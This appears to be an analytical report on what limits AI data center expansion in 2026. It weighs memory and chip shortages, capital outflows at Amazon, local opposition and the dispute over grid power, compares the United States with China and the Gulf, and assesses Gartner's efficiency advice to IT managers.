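The shortage of high-bandwidth memory has already raised costs, and for Amazon a rise in memory prices can matter more than a rise in electricity prices. The company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher prices for memory and other components. Spread over five years, the extra $20 billion is $4 billion a year, enough to pay the annual electricity bills of almost seven of Epoch's one-gigawatt sites.

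Advanced chip packaging also limits expansion, but that limit can change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Either packaging capacity grew quickly or Google got a larger share of it.

The continuing shortage of AI chips is evidence that power is not the only important limit, because companies would have little reason to compete for chips they could not switch on. But the evidence is not conclusive, because some companies may be buying chips early for sites that will get power later.

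Capital is becoming a limit even for the richest companies. Over the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on its operations and investments than it took in, after a surplus of $14.8 billion the year before. Its shares fell 7% after it announced the results (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet's shares had also fallen sharply after it reported slower growth and a larger outflow of cash.

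Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers, so faster growth uses up more cash at first. A firm that has secured power but cannot borrow will not expand. A loss of investor confidence would affect nearly every company at once, while a power shortage mostly affects companies planning sites in the same region.

### Blocked and delayed projects

Local opposition can stop a data center that has a grid connection, chips and financing. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents "blocked or delayed" between January and March 2026. The Next Web's headline, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026), left out "delayed", although a project that opens six months late still uses electricity for many years.

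Data Center Watch's free summary does not separate the two groups or list the projects. The total is hard to check because Data Center Watch sells those details. It describes the quarter as roughly matching all of 2025, but the quarter's total was about 17% below the $156 billion that The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives for that year. Data Center Watch reported $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025, most of that year's total, so a few very large projects can greatly change the count.

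The dollar figure is also hard to convert into power. If the announced values include chips and servers, $130 billion would pay for about 3 GW at Epoch's $44 billion per gigawatt. If they cover only buildings and other infrastructure, at $14 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 9 GW. Gartner expects worldwide "power demand" to rise by 28 GW in 2026, so canceling 3 to 9 GW would be significant. But most of these projects would have opened over several years, and some may still open.

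The spread of organized opposition is clearer. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine's moratorium failed by one vote in the House. A pause followed in Texas, which made public consent a limit that companies could not remove simply by paying more for power.

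### The dispute over how much power matters

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls access to electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia and says developers care far more about how quickly they can connect than about the price of power. The magazine Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck but attributes it to slow grid connections, not a shortage of energy. In a 2025 policy paper, Anthropic blamed the bottleneck on years of regulatory delay.

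Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), the main dissent, argues that power bottlenecks will add months, not years, to construction times. Chips cost roughly ten times as much as power, so companies that can afford the chips will also pay extra for electricity. Even if the price of power tripled, it would still cost much less than the computing equipment.

Epoch assumes that American AI data centers will need about 100 GW in 2030. It expects GE Vernova and Siemens Energy to produce more than 200 GW of gas turbines by then. Solar installations could add another 200 GW at the 2024 pace, though Epoch counts only about a fifth of that as usable for data centers. Epoch also relies on the Duke University estimate of how much load flexible customers could add to existing grids.

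The gas estimate should be reduced substantially. The two manufacturers sell worldwide, and Epoch puts the American share of their revenue at 20 to 40%. If the United States received that share of 200 GW, and grid planners could rely on 80% of it at peak times, it would provide 32 to 64 GW. Some of this would serve other customers or replace retiring plants, leaving less for data centers. Epoch acknowledges that nobody has tested flexible demand on the scale its argument needs.

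Events in 2026 also count against the more optimistic parts of the argument. PJM fell short of its capacity requirement again, Texas paused connections, and most onsite gas projects had not begun construction when the IEA examined them. But the largest companies have kept opening sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

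Both sides may be right about different delays. A site in Northern Virginia can take seven years to get power, while a company with many possible locations loses only months by building elsewhere. Access to power then affects where large companies build more than whether they can expand. A smaller company with one site and one planned connection has fewer alternatives, so access to power may help the largest firms increase their lead.

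### The United States, China and the Gulf

China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a newsletter article, reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and wind and solar plants produce well below their full capacity on average. If the Chinese plants averaged a fifth of capacity, Epoch's allowance for solar, they would generate about 760 TWh a year, more than Gartner expects all the world's data centers to use in 2027.

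The number and quality of its chips limit China's AI computing more than electricity does. Its abundant power lets it use less efficient chips, but it still has to make or import enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

The slow growth of American electricity supply is also a poor measure of how fast the country could build. Epoch points out that demand was nearly flat for decades and that inflation-adjusted prices barely changed over the last twenty years, so utilities had little reason to expand. But the grid's current backlog shows that utilities cannot increase supply as quickly as AI companies can order servers.

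Physical security now limits data center expansion in the Gulf. The IEA reports that attackers have targeted data centers in conflict zones and that the Middle East conflict may affect where companies put new ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail AI's expansion worldwide, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Cheap local energy has limited value if investors think a site is unsafe or if Gulf funds have less to spend on data centers elsewhere.

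Power therefore seems to limit AI expansion more in the United States than in China, where chips are scarcer. If electricity supply alone determined how much AI computing a country had, China would already have far more than the United States.

### Gartner's advice to its clients

Gartner advises corporate IT managers to prioritize efficiency upgrades, secure grid access, and invest in efficient cooling and edge computing, which processes data at small sites near the people or machines that use it. Most of these managers are not building gigawatt data centers, so the advice has to work for much smaller sites.

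Better cooling is especially valuable where a site cannot get more power. The IEA puts the average PUE of enterprise sites at 1.89, so a site with that PUE and a 10 MW limit has 5.3 MW for computing. Lowering the PUE to 1.4 would leave 7.1 MW, or 35% more. A new site with a PUE of 1.14 has much less to gain, since eliminating all overhead would add only 14%. Replacing old servers with more efficient ones can also make room for more computing within the same limit.

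The advice to secure grid access fits the evidence on the cost of delay, but a company can do little to speed up a utility's construction. Many clients could instead rent space or cloud services from an operator that already has power, which would avoid the wait but might cost more when capacity is scarce.

Edge computing is a weaker remedy. It can move some work to places with spare grid capacity, and it suits tasks that need a quick response, such as controlling factory equipment. But small sites usually have more overhead than large ones, so total electricity use could rise. Edge computing also does little for training the largest models. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they start splitting training runs among distant locations.

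Gartner's announcement does not mention flexible demand, which may get some clients connected sooner than any of Gartner's recommendations. Flexible demand works well for model training and other jobs that can pause for a few hours. A hospital's patient records or a bank's payment system would need batteries or backup generators to keep running through an interruption that long.
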